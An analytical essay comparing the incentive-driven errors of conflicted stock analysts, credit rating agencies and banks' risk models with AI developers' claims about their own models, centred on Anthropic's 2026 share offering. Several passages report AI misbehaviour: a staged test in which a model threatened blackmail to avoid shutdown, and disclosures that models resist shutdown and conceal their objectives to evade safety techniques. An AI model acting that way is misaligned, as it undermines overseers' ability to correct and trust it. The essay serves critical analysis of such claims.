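# What the record of conflicted analysts and credit raters teaches about AI developers' claims about their own systems

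## What did conflicted forecasters in finance do, and what do AI developers claim?

Companies that build advanced AI systems also supply much of what outsiders know about those systems. A developer tests its own model, publishes the results, predicts what its later models will be able to do and judges whether the current one is safe enough to release. It also sells access to the model and raises money from investors based on its prospects. Its judgements may well be accurate, but it has a financial stake in them.

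Stock analysts at investment banks have long published opinions on companies that pay their employers, and credit rating agencies have long graded bonds for the firms that sell them. Their position is comparable to that of AI developers who make claims about their own systems. Economists can measure the errors in these opinions by comparing them with later share prices and defaults. That record is a useful guide to AI developers' claims only where the conditions that produced the errors also apply to AI developers.

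### Stock analysts

A sell-side analyst works for a bank or broker and publishes forecasts of companies' earnings and recommendations to buy, hold or sell their shares. The analyst bases the forecasts on information gathered from a company's managers, customers and suppliers, and presents them to fund managers and other investors. Investors reward useful research by trading through the analyst's employer, which earns commissions on the trades.

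Another part of the same bank earns fees from the companies themselves by arranging their share sales and advising them on mergers. An affiliated analyst is one who covers a company that pays their employer such fees. Investors want the analyst's honest opinion of the company, but the company wants a favourable one and can take its business to another bank.

Analysts' pay in the 1990s depended partly on their reputation and partly on the revenue they brought in, according to *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999). The main measure of reputation was an annual poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. Analysts who helped to win share offerings could receive bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. A Morgan Stanley memo, which the Wall Street Journal reported in 1992, also described a policy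 that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Distinguishing bias from scatter helps show what such pressure might do to a forecast. Bias is error that leans one way on average, and scatter is the spread of forecasts around the truth. Suppose that four companies each earn $1.00 a share. Analyst A had forecast $0.80, $1.20, $0.90 and $1.10, and Analyst B had forecast $1.10, $1.20, $1.15 and $1.15. Both missed by 15 cents on average, but A's errors cancel out, so A's forecasts have scatter without bias. B's forecasts were all too high, with a bias of 15 cents. A reader who knew B's habit could subtract 15 cents from each of B's forecasts and then miss by only 2.5 cents on average, but no fixed adjustment would improve A's.

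These figures don't show why B forecasts too high. B may expect $1.00 but publish $1.15 to please a client, which is strategic distortion, or B may believe the $1.15 forecast, which is sincere optimism. The remedies differ because a penalty for misleading investors may deter an analyst who knows the forecast is inflated, but is much less likely to deter one who believes it.

Michaely and Womack looked for analyst bias in the period after a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The bank that leads the sale, called the lead underwriter, examines the company, sets the price and finds the buyers. Its analyst usually starts publishing on the company soon afterwards. This analyst's advice could plausibly have been better than anyone else's, since the underwriter had spent months learning about the business. If so, the shares that underwriters' analysts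 recommended should have done better than those recommended by other analysts.

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the first year after each offering, they found 214 new buy recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analyst and 102 from analysts at other firms. In the first two months, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 75 buy recommendations and all other analysts issued 50, although each company had only one lead underwriter and many other brokers could have covered it. There were only three sell recommendations, none from an underwriter.

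The study compared each share's return over the following year with the return on shares of companies of similar size. The shares that underwriters' analysts recommended lagged this benchmark by 5.3% on average, while those that other analysts recommended beat it by 13.1%. Adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation reduced the gap only from 18.4 percentage points to 15.5. Of 14 major underwriters, 12 did worse when recommending their own clients than when recommending companies that another bank had brought to market, so the gap did not come from a few incompetent banks.

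This is one sample of newly listed companies from two years, and returns on such shares vary enormously. Of the companies recommended by underwriters' analysts, 41% beat the benchmark over the year, compared with 51% of those recommended by other analysts. An investor who followed one or two recommendations could not have detected this difference. It appears only when someone collects a couple of hundred recommendations and sorts them by whether the analyst worked for the company's underwriter.

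The evidence on earnings forecasts was also less clear than that on recommendations. Among the earlier studies that Michaely and Womack review, Dugar and Nathan (1995) found affiliated analysts more optimistic but, on average, about as accurate as their unaffiliated competitors. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (1997) found affiliated analysts' forecasts significantly more optimistic.

It is harder to establish why the underwriters' recommendations were biased. Michaely and Womack favour the explanation that the bias was strategic. Shares had typically fallen by 1.6% in the 30 trading days before an underwriter's buy recommendation, but had risen by 4.1% before one from another firm. That looks like an attempt to prop up a client's share price, yet an analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 at the offering would also think it a bargain at $14. Michaely and Womack also discuss a selection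 effect. A company may hire the bank that values it most highly, and if several banks value it honestly, the highest estimate will tend to be too high. The chosen underwriter then starts out optimistic without intending to mislead anyone.

Because the price data could not decisively distinguish between these explanations, the study also surveyed 26 finance professionals. Of these, 23 chose the strategic explanation, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. The bankers' answers deserve some weight because they reflect badly on their own trade. But the questionnaire offered only two options, strategy and selection, and people's opinions about motives are weak evidence. The cause of the bias is therefore much less well established than its existence.

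### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower, or a particular bond, is to default. Grades usually run from AAA, the best, to D, for a borrower already in default, and those of BBB− and above count as "investment grade". *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a rating as a prediction based on the agency's models, assumptions and, in part, subjective judgement. A rating is not a guarantee, and it does not address whether the bond's price is fair. The bulletin also says there is no agreed way to measure how accurate ratings are.

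The largest agencies charge the seller of the security, under a model called issuer-pays. The SEC acknowledges that a strict agency may lose the client to a more generous competitor. Adam Lashinsky noted in Fortune in October 2007 that agencies had a further incentive because their fee depended on the sale going through. Charging investors instead would not fully remove the problem, because an investor who already holds a bond may prefer a high rating and one about to buy may prefer a low one.

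The conflict became a public issue over structured securities. These are claims on a pool of loans, such as home mortgages, cut into slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Since the lowest slices take the first losses, an agency could rate the top slice AAA even when many of the underlying loans were risky. In a 2010 opening statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said that the three leading agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

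During the housing boom, the rating agencies gave AAA grades to many structured securities that they later downgraded, often to below investment grade (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to explain the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies to judge risk for them.

Critics blamed the issuer-pays model. The agencies' defenders replied that the ratings had rested partly on an expectation, shared by many respected observers, that house prices would hold up. That expectation would explain why the errors all went in the same direction, even if nobody inflated a rating for a client. The Congressional Research Service also reports that ratings of ordinary corporate bonds did not suffer the same problems. Borrowers pay for those ratings too, so who pays cannot be the whole explanation.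 The nature of the new securities, or the money to be made from them, must also have mattered.

### AI developers and their documents

Lawyers class analysts and rating agencies as gatekeepers. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that investors know less about a company than the company does, and that gatekeepers narrow this gap by monitoring, rating or certifying the company. AI already has some gatekeepers, including established audit firms and small specialist companies.

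*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI systems relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who granted deeper access could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. So for many questions about a new model, the public must rely mainly on what the developer says.

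A credit rating comes from a third party, whoever pays for it. A developer that assesses its own model is more like a borrower rating its own bonds. Its conflict of interest is more direct than a rating agency's, but also more visible, because the developer is plainly not a neutral party.

Developers assess their own systems in three main types of document. One is the safety policy, which sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The safeguards might include filters on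 the model's answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the tests it ran, the model's capabilities and behaviour, and the risks it found. System cards often contain results that embarrass the developer, which counts in their favour, but the developer decides how much detail to include. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information of this sort rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail for an outsider to know whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

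A risk report is a written argument about how much danger a developer's models pose under current safeguards. The developer bases it on test results and on facts about its own operations, such as who inside the company can use a model and how closely staff monitor it. Test results alone cannot show how dangerous a model is, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none.

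### Five kinds of claim

The claims in these documents, and in related blog posts and interviews, fall into five kinds. They differ in how much judgement they involve and in what could later prove them wrong. To illustrate each kind, suppose a developer releases a model in October 2026.

A developer's account of its model begins with test scores, such as 86 of 100 programming problems solved. This is a measurement that anyone with the same problems and the same access could repeat, though the number depends on the developer's choices, such as how many attempts the model had at each problem and which tests to report. Concluding from the score that the model can do a programmer's job requires a judgement beyond what any test score measures.

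The developer then forecasts that by December 2028 its systems will complete month-long research projects without human direction. Of the five kinds of claim, this is the closest to an analyst's earnings forecast, because people can check it against events on a set date. The result may be less clear-cut, though, because accounting rules define a company's earnings, whereas the developer and its critics could easily disagree about what counts as a research project or as human direction.

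The developer next decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It may announce, for example, that the model does not reach the level at which its policy would require extra safeguards against biological weapons. The developer must reduce uncertain evidence to a yes or a no, much as a rating agency must place a borderline company above or below the line between BBB− and BB+. It can also apply the safeguards without deciding either way, because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Readers need to know which of these the developer has done, since "we found no evidence of the ability" is a much weaker statement than "we showed that the ability is absent".

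The developer's risk report concludes that the chance of the model contributing to a catastrophe under current safeguards is "very low". Like a AAA grade, this overall rating reduces many separate assumptions to a word or two. The assumptions concern what the model can do, what it tends to do unprompted, how well the safeguards work and how determined an attacker might be. An error in any one of these could make the rating wrong.

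Finally, the developer reports how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Outsiders watch this figure because a company whose models help build better ones could advance faster than past trends suggest. There is no standard way to measure it. Suppose a typical project used to take ten weeks, with four for writing code and six for running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI halves the coding time, the project takes eight weeks. The developer can truthfully say that its staff now write code twice as fast, or that its projects move 1.25 times as fast. It might add that AI writes most of the code, but that would not by itself show that research had sped up.

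## What does a developer gain from each kind of claim?

An affiliated analyst has a steady incentive to be too favourable, so readers know which way to correct. An AI developer, however, gains when people think its models are capable and when people think they are safe. These aims conflict when a useful skill is also dangerous, as in cybersecurity. Mint's *Anthropic has a path to be the next Apple* reports that analysts at the broker Baird see cybersecurity as a way for Anthropic to enlarge its market. But a model that can find flaws in a customer's software can also find them for an attacker. A high score on cybersecurity tests attracts buyers and also brings the model closer to a capability threshold.

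The table below applies this reasoning to the five kinds of claim. "Higher" means more capable, more dangerous or faster, depending on the claim. The last column contains predictions based on incentives, and nobody has yet measured whether they hold.

| Kind of claim | Who rewards a higher figure | Who rewards a lower figure | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Customers comparing models, investors, recruits | For ordinary skills, almost nobody. For dangerous skills, regulators and the managers who pay for safeguards | Too high for ordinary skills, uncertain for dangerous ones |
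| Forecast of what later models will do | Investors buying future growth, recruits who want to work on the leading system | Regulators, anxious customers, managers who want a target they can beat | Too high over several years, possibly too low over the next few months |
| Judgement on a capability threshold | Outside safety researchers, some buyers of security tools | Managers who must pay for safeguards or delay a launch, investors who dislike delay | Too low ("not reached") |
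| Overall risk rating | Lawyers who prefer a disclosed risk to a hidden one | Customers, regulators, insurers, investors | Too low |
| Speed-up of the developer's own research | Investors, recruits | Regulators, and managers wherever the figure triggers safeguards | Too high for investors, too low where safeguards depend on it |

Stock analysts already reward claims about research speed-up. The broker Citizens rated Anthropic's shares "Market Outperform" partly because of Claude's role in building its own successor, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?*. The supporting figure, from Anthropic's prospectus, was that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure research speed, but a developer that sees analysts respond to such figures has a reason to publish more of them.

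A finding that a model has crossed a threshold costs the developer money, because it triggers the extra safeguards promised in Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*. Safeguards take staff time, and filters turn away some legitimate customers along with the dangerous ones. Safeguards can also delay a release, and Mint reports that Baird regards Anthropic's frequent releases as good for the shares. The pressure to say "not reached" should be strongest for the first model to approach a threshold, because once the developer has built the safeguards, declaring that the next model needs them costs much less.

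It is less clear how severely investors punish caution. Before the share offering, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might mark the company down as slow and too safe. After Anthropic later delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Coverage Initiated by Analysts at CLSA* classed the delay as bad news for the stock, yet the shares were up 4.4% that day. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) reported that they rose even as chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to pace development, though it also reported a favourable rating from Baird. One day's price reflects too many things to settle the matter, but it gives no sign of a heavy penalty.

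### Are warnings of danger a form of marketing?

Public warnings about AI are hard to place in the table because critics and defenders disagree about whether they hurt the developer. Critics argue that a company which calls its technology a threat to humanity is also telling buyers how powerful that technology is. If the company then presents itself as unusually careful, the warning gives buyers a reason to choose it over a rival. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* said that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point", and noted that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

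Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, makes a political version of the argument. Anthropic has made support for regulation part of its brand, but it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. On this view, Anthropic gains a reputation for responsibility while helping to choose the rules it will have to follow. But a company could also take these positions because it thinks the second bill is better written, so they don't establish a motive on their own.

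Those who take the warnings at face value point out that issuing them can harm the developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic has told investors its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation. The company also told them that the government might target its employees' visas, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* stresses that the filing does not establish that any such action has begun. These are harms the company says it may face, and it has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of in such a filing.

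The dispute with the Pentagon provides evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the refusal, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

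That cost was real, but Anthropic incurred it mainly by refusing a customer's terms. It shows that the company will give up revenue over some uses of its models, which is relevant to its character. It is weaker evidence about whether a speech or blog post on the dangers of AI loses the company money.

A warning can be sincere and still attract customers, just as a surgeon who believes an operation is difficult may win patients by saying so. To show that a warning is a marketing device, critics would need evidence that the developer privately believes the danger is smaller than it claims. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, accusing the leading developers of gambling with people's lives, and a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Someone who gives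 up a job over a danger has little commercial reason to exaggerate it. At least some of the people closest to the models evidently believe the warnings, though one resignation doesn't show what executives think.

Warnings about AI in general differ from admissions about a developer's own product. "Advanced AI could be catastrophic" applies equally to every competitor and makes the technology sound impressive. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models' aims match its own "may decline as a result". A business customer who believed that would have a reason to hesitate, so the admission comes much closer to a claim against interest, meaning a statement that hurts the speaker if people believe it.

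### What Anthropic told its investors

These admissions come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026, before its IPO. A registration statement includes the prospectus, which describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential buyers of its shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted 93 pages on risk out of 335, or 28%. Those pages cover routine matters such as keeping key staff, as well as "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and errors that one generation of models might pass on to the next.

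The company was warning people about its product while asking them for money, but this was less of a claim against interest than it looks, because US securities law gives companies a reason to disclose risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that leaves out an important fact. A company therefore loses very little by listing a risk that never materialises, but may have to pay damages if it omits one that does. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

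The law can't fully explain the length of Anthropic's list of risk factors. Its rival SpaceX went public in June under the same rules and used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, according to Boston 25 News. That is about 15%, roughly half of Anthropic's share. Anthropic may have more risks to report, or its staff may believe in them more strongly. Its earlier public warnings probably mattered too. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so a prospectus that never mentioned the possibility would have been hard to defend in court. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it warned investors that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

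The prospectus is therefore good evidence of which dangers Anthropic and its lawyers consider worth naming, but poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks they are. The catastrophe warnings use "could" and "may", which fit a one-in-ten chance as well as a one-in-a-million chance. Unless the catastrophe happened, no later event would show whether the company had exaggerated. Chakravorti also objects that the document counts harms only if they might cost Anthropic's shareholders money. A developer can fill 93 pages on that basis and still leave out harms that fall entirely on other people.

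Admitting to existential risk does not seem to have made it hard for Anthropic to raise money. Anthropic and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and investors had asked for nearly seven times the number available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Investors may have thought the danger remote, or may have already heard the warnings and allowed for them. They may also have reasoned that human extinction would make the rest of their portfolio worthless too, so avoiding Anthropic's shares would not protect them.

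### The shares and the analysts who now cover them

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed that day at $97.17, briefly traded below the $83 offer price on 24 November and were at about $111 a week later. Sell-side analysts therefore now cover Anthropic, and the old conflict of interest applies to what they write about it. Business Standard's *Wall Street banks set for banner year* reports that 22 banks are sharing about $550 million for underwriting the offering, and that the lead underwriters, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, are receiving more than $110 million each.

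Underwriters' analysts had to wait about ten days after the offering, until around 30 November, to publish, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktienanalyse* (2026). *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) lists 14 analysts' opinions up to 1 December, with 12 buy ratings, two holds and no sells. Neither lead underwriter is on the list. HSBC, Baird and CLSA all began coverage on 30 November or 1 December, which is consistent with membership of the underwriting group but doesn't prove it.

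Ten of the 14 firms had started coverage earlier, while underwriters' analysts still had to stay silent, so they presumably weren't underwriters. All ten recommended buying. Firms evidently don't need a fee from this offering to cover it favourably, although they may still want trading commissions or a role in a future one. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the shares at about $76, according to Asianet Newsable. That is below the lowest price target on the list, HSBC's $90, though a target is a prediction of the future price and so will usually exceed an estimate of present value.

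Michaely and Womack's comparison of underwriters' analysts with other analysts requires a year of returns, so nobody can repeat it for Anthropic before late 2027. Even then, the returns on one company's shares would provide almost no evidence about whether the analysts were biased.

### Comparing what one speaker tells different audiences

Michaely and Womack could not tell from share prices whether affiliated analysts believed their own recommendations. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar proposed a way to find out in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014). An analyst publishes both a recommendation and an earnings forecast for the same company. Small investors tend to take a "buy" literally, while large investors are more sceptical of recommendations and pay closer attention to the forecasts. The company's managers also care about the forecast, because they look good when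 they report earnings above it.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar reasoned that a sincere optimist will be too positive in both recommendations and forecasts, while an analyst who distorts strategically will issue a glowing recommendation with a more modest forecast. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share. Analyst C says "strong buy" and forecasts $1.10. Analyst D also says "strong buy" but forecasts $0.97. If the company earns $1.00, C's forecast was too high, which fits C's enthusiasm. D has encouraged small investors to buy and also given the managers a target they could beat.

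One such pair proves nothing about D, who may honestly think the company will have a poor quarter and its shares are still cheap. The evidence comes from the pattern across many analysts and companies. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that strategic distortion was common, and more common where analysts had stronger incentives to distort. This finding supports the view of the bankers in Michaely and Womack's survey, and it is based on what analysts published rather than on opinions about their motives.

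The same test can be applied to Anthropic, whose prospectus, system cards and sales material are aimed at different readers. The prospectus has to satisfy investors and possibly a court. Researchers and regulators read the system cards closely. The clearest sales material from the offering is the website Anthropic built for it, which has a founders' letter, a video for investors and financial highlights.

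Anthropic's documents are consistent about misbehaviour by its models. The company told investors that models might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It had already described this behaviour in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after a staged test in which the model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The offering website differs in emphasis. It opens with the prospect of faster science and cures for major diseases "if managed well", and gives prominence to quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. It also mentions risk, and one chapter of the video covers safety research. Most honest companies choose what to emphasise, which is less serious than telling two audiences different facts.

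The share of work done by Claude is a better test because Anthropic used it for two opposing purposes. The claim that Claude accounts for over 90% of code contributions helps persuade investors that Anthropic has an advantage. In its risk factors, Anthropic also said that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, so a misbehaving model could undermine its safety work. Anthropic described Claude's contribution as large both when doing so helped the share price and when it didn't. By Malmendier and Shanthikumar's reasoning, this consistency suggests that Anthropic sincerely believes the claim.

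However, both statements were addressed to investors, and neither triggered any safeguards. A harder test would compare the speed-up Anthropic describes to investors with the one it uses when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic told investors that Claude was transforming its research but described the effect as modest in its risk report, it would be doing what analyst D did. The comparison is valid only if both documents refer to research speed and not to a share of code.

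Anthropic's statements about control are in more tension. It warned investors in its risk factors that AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A company can promise to try while warning that it might fail, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who heard only the promise would be more reassured than someone who read the risk factors. The six-week training delay is some evidence that the promise is sincere.

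These comparisons show differences of emphasis but no clear case of two incompatible figures. This is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a handful of statements from one company offers few chances to detect strategic distortion, whereas stock analysts produce thousands of paired recommendations and forecasts. The law also requires the company to set out risks in its prospectus, so the prospectus would sound more pessimistic than the sales material even if both were sincere.

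### Banks that estimate their own risk

When a developer judges its own model, the result determines which costly precautions the developer must take. Large banks have been in a similar position since regulators began letting them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

Capital here means money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banks generally regard it as more expensive than borrowed money. The international Basel standards require more capital for riskier loans. Under a simple 8% rule, a bank that lends €100 million needs €8 million of capital if the loan counts in full. If the bank's own model supports counting the loan at half its value, the bank needs only €4 million. A low estimate of risk saves the bank money, much as a finding of "threshold not reached" saves a developer the cost of safeguards.

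Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks moved their loans to the model-based system in stages, so for a time some loans had capital requirements based on the bank's own estimates while comparable loans remained under standard rules. With records of individual loans, the researchers could compare the estimated chance of default with actual defaults.

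The banks' estimates were systematically too low, and the error was larger at banks that had more to gain from it. Loans under the model-based system defaulted more often than the others, even though the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their staff knew the loans were riskier than the reported figures implied. Without that evidence, the low estimates might be explained as an honest mistake in a new model. The interest rates probably reflected the risk more accurately than the estimates given to supervisors, because a bank would lose money if it set a rate too low.

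Outsiders could look for similar evidence about AI developers. If a developer says that a model poses little danger, they could check whether it lets all its staff use the model freely, how much it spends on guarding against theft, and what liability it refuses to accept in contracts with customers. Such decisions cost the developer money if it gets them wrong, so they may reveal its beliefs better than an adjective in a risk report. But this kind of evidence can be misread. For example, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. Insurers can refuse a risk because the possible loss is enormous, even when they think it very unlikely.

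*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, examined banks' trading. Banks report their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small fraction of trading days. If a bank reports accurately at the 1% level, its losses should exceed that figure on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on ten, the bank has probably been reporting too little risk. The researchers counted these breaches and compared them with the bank's capital in the previous quarter.

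Banks had substantially more breaches after their capital fell. The figures were least reliable when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most needed them. To test whether the shortage of capital was causing the underreporting, the researchers also used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and the results supported that explanation.

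Their finding suggests that a developer's bias will also vary with its circumstances. A reader should be most suspicious of a reassuring threshold judgement when the developer is short of money or behind a rival, or when a different answer would delay an important launch. A well-funded developer can more easily be honest. Amodei made a similar argument on listing day, saying that Anthropic's stronger finances strengthened its resolve. The company expected to receive $104.8 billion from the offering and a separate private sale of shares. But it also has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to CNA's *Anthropic draws bullish Wall Street calls ahead of Nasdaq debut*. It will therefore need rapid growth for years, and a long pause would still be expensive.

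The comparison with banks fails in several respects, most importantly in the direction of the incentive. A bank almost never gains by telling its supervisor that its loans are riskier than they are, but a developer may gain from a high estimate of its model's abilities, even dangerous ones, because customers pay for capability. We should therefore expect banks' risk estimates to tend to be too low, but we can expect the same of developers only for particular claims, as in the table.

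Banks also make thousands of loans and trade every working day, so their errors accumulate quickly enough for researchers to measure. A developer releases a few major models a year, and nobody can check its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe against a count of past ones. Default also has a fairly clear definition, but two competent people could examine the same model and disagree about whether it gives an amateur "substantial" help with a weapon.

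Supervisors set the capital rule that a bank's model is used to meet, and they must approve the model. A bank that finds its capital requirement too expensive can lobby for a change or adjust its model, but it cannot rewrite the requirement. Developers largely write their own thresholds and can revise them. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and replaced it with goals that it would publish and grade itself.

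Anthropic's governance differs in ways that may work in its favour. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company will generally have the power to choose a majority of the board. Directors chosen by the trust may put less pressure on staff to reach a convenient answer. But employees write the risk reports, and many of those employees will own shares.

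## Does the need to be believed next time keep forecasters honest?

When critics accused rating agencies of deliberately inflating grades before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies replied that doing so would have put their reputation at too much risk. An AI developer could offer the same defence, since people who discover that it misled them about one model may not believe its claims about the next. How well this threat keeps the developer honest depends on what the developer gains by misleading people, how likely they are to find out, and how much business it would then lose.

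### When does honesty pay?

Economists analyse this problem as a repeated game, a mathematical model in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a forecaster earns a profit of R in every period in which its audience believes it. It can gain an extra g today by inflating one claim. The audience has a chance q of finding out, and if it does, nobody believes the forecaster again and the forecaster loses all its future profit. The forecaster values later money less than money today, so it multiplies next period's profit by a fraction δ, the following period's by δ², and so on.

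The future profit at stake is δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which adds up to δR/(1−δ). Inflating the claim brings in g for certain and loses that sum with probability q. Honesty therefore pays if

g ≤ q × δR/(1−δ)

Let each period be a year and let R equal 1, so that g is measured in years of profit. A patient forecaster with δ = 0.9 has nine years' profit at stake. If the audience has an even chance of finding out (q = 0.5), the right side is 4.5, so inflation is worthwhile only if it gains more than 4.5 years' profit. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the right side falls to 0.45, and a gain of half a year's profit is enough. An impatient forecaster with δ = 0.5 has only one year's profit at stake, so even at q = 0.5 the right side is just 0.5, almost as low as for the patient forecaster with a 5% chance of exposure.

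A company that might run out of money next year, or that expects a rival to overtake it, has good reason to give later profits little weight, so a low δ need not mean that the forecaster is greedy or short-sighted.

The condition describes strategic distortion, though the threat of exposure may also lead sincere optimists to check their work more carefully. It assumes that people never again believe a forecaster who has been exposed. If they start believing the forecaster again after two years, only 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 years' profit is at stake, and an even chance of exposure deters only gains of up to 0.86 years' profit. Delaying exposure by ten years also weakens the threat, lowering the original limit from 4.5 to about 1.6 and giving the forecaster time to publish more inflated claims.

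A company also has no single decision-maker who weighs g against R. The executive who approves a claim may leave before anyone disproves it. The calculation includes only the forecaster's own losses, not any harm to people who relied on the claim.

### Rating agencies in a boom

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) applies this reasoning to rating agencies. In its model, an agency studies an investment and privately learns, with some error, whether it is good or bad. The seller sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Sellers don't pay for bad ratings, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the agency rates an investment as good against its own evidence and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss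 from damage to its reputation.

In this model, an inflated rating is exposed if the agency's evidence of a bad investment is right and the investment defaults. Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time and bad investments default 10% of the time, so an inflated rating has an 8% chance of exposure. If the agency's reputation is worth nine years' profit, the expected loss from inflating a rating is 0.72 years' profit, and the agency gains by doing so for a fee worth one year's profit. In a recession, bad investments might default 40% of the time. The expected loss would then be 2.88 years' profit, and the same agency would rate honestly.

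A boom also raises the gain. An inflated rating is valuable to a seller only because some buyers take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues call these buyers "trusting" and suggest they might include pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how their investments perform. Sophisticated buyers, such as hedge funds, recognize an inflated rating because they understand the agency's incentives. When defaults are rare, fewer buyers do their own checks, so g rises as q falls. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also treat the value of a reputation as changing with fee income, default rates and expectations about the future.

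The evidence fits this account. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, in a study reviewed by Bolton and colleagues, found that the quality of ratings on mortgage securities declined as sales soared between 2005 and mid-2007. The agencies later downgraded securities from those years far more severely than earlier ones. But a boom also makes people sincerely optimistic about house prices, which would produce the same decline at the same time.

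Another study in their review, by He, Qian and Strahan, helps separate the two explanations. It found that among mortgage securities sold between 2004 and 2006, those from large issuers later lost more value than those from small issuers. An agency has more to gain by pleasing a large client, whereas shared optimism about house prices should have affected both groups. Large issuers might still have sold worse loans in ways no agency could detect, so the comparison supports the incentive explanation without proving it.

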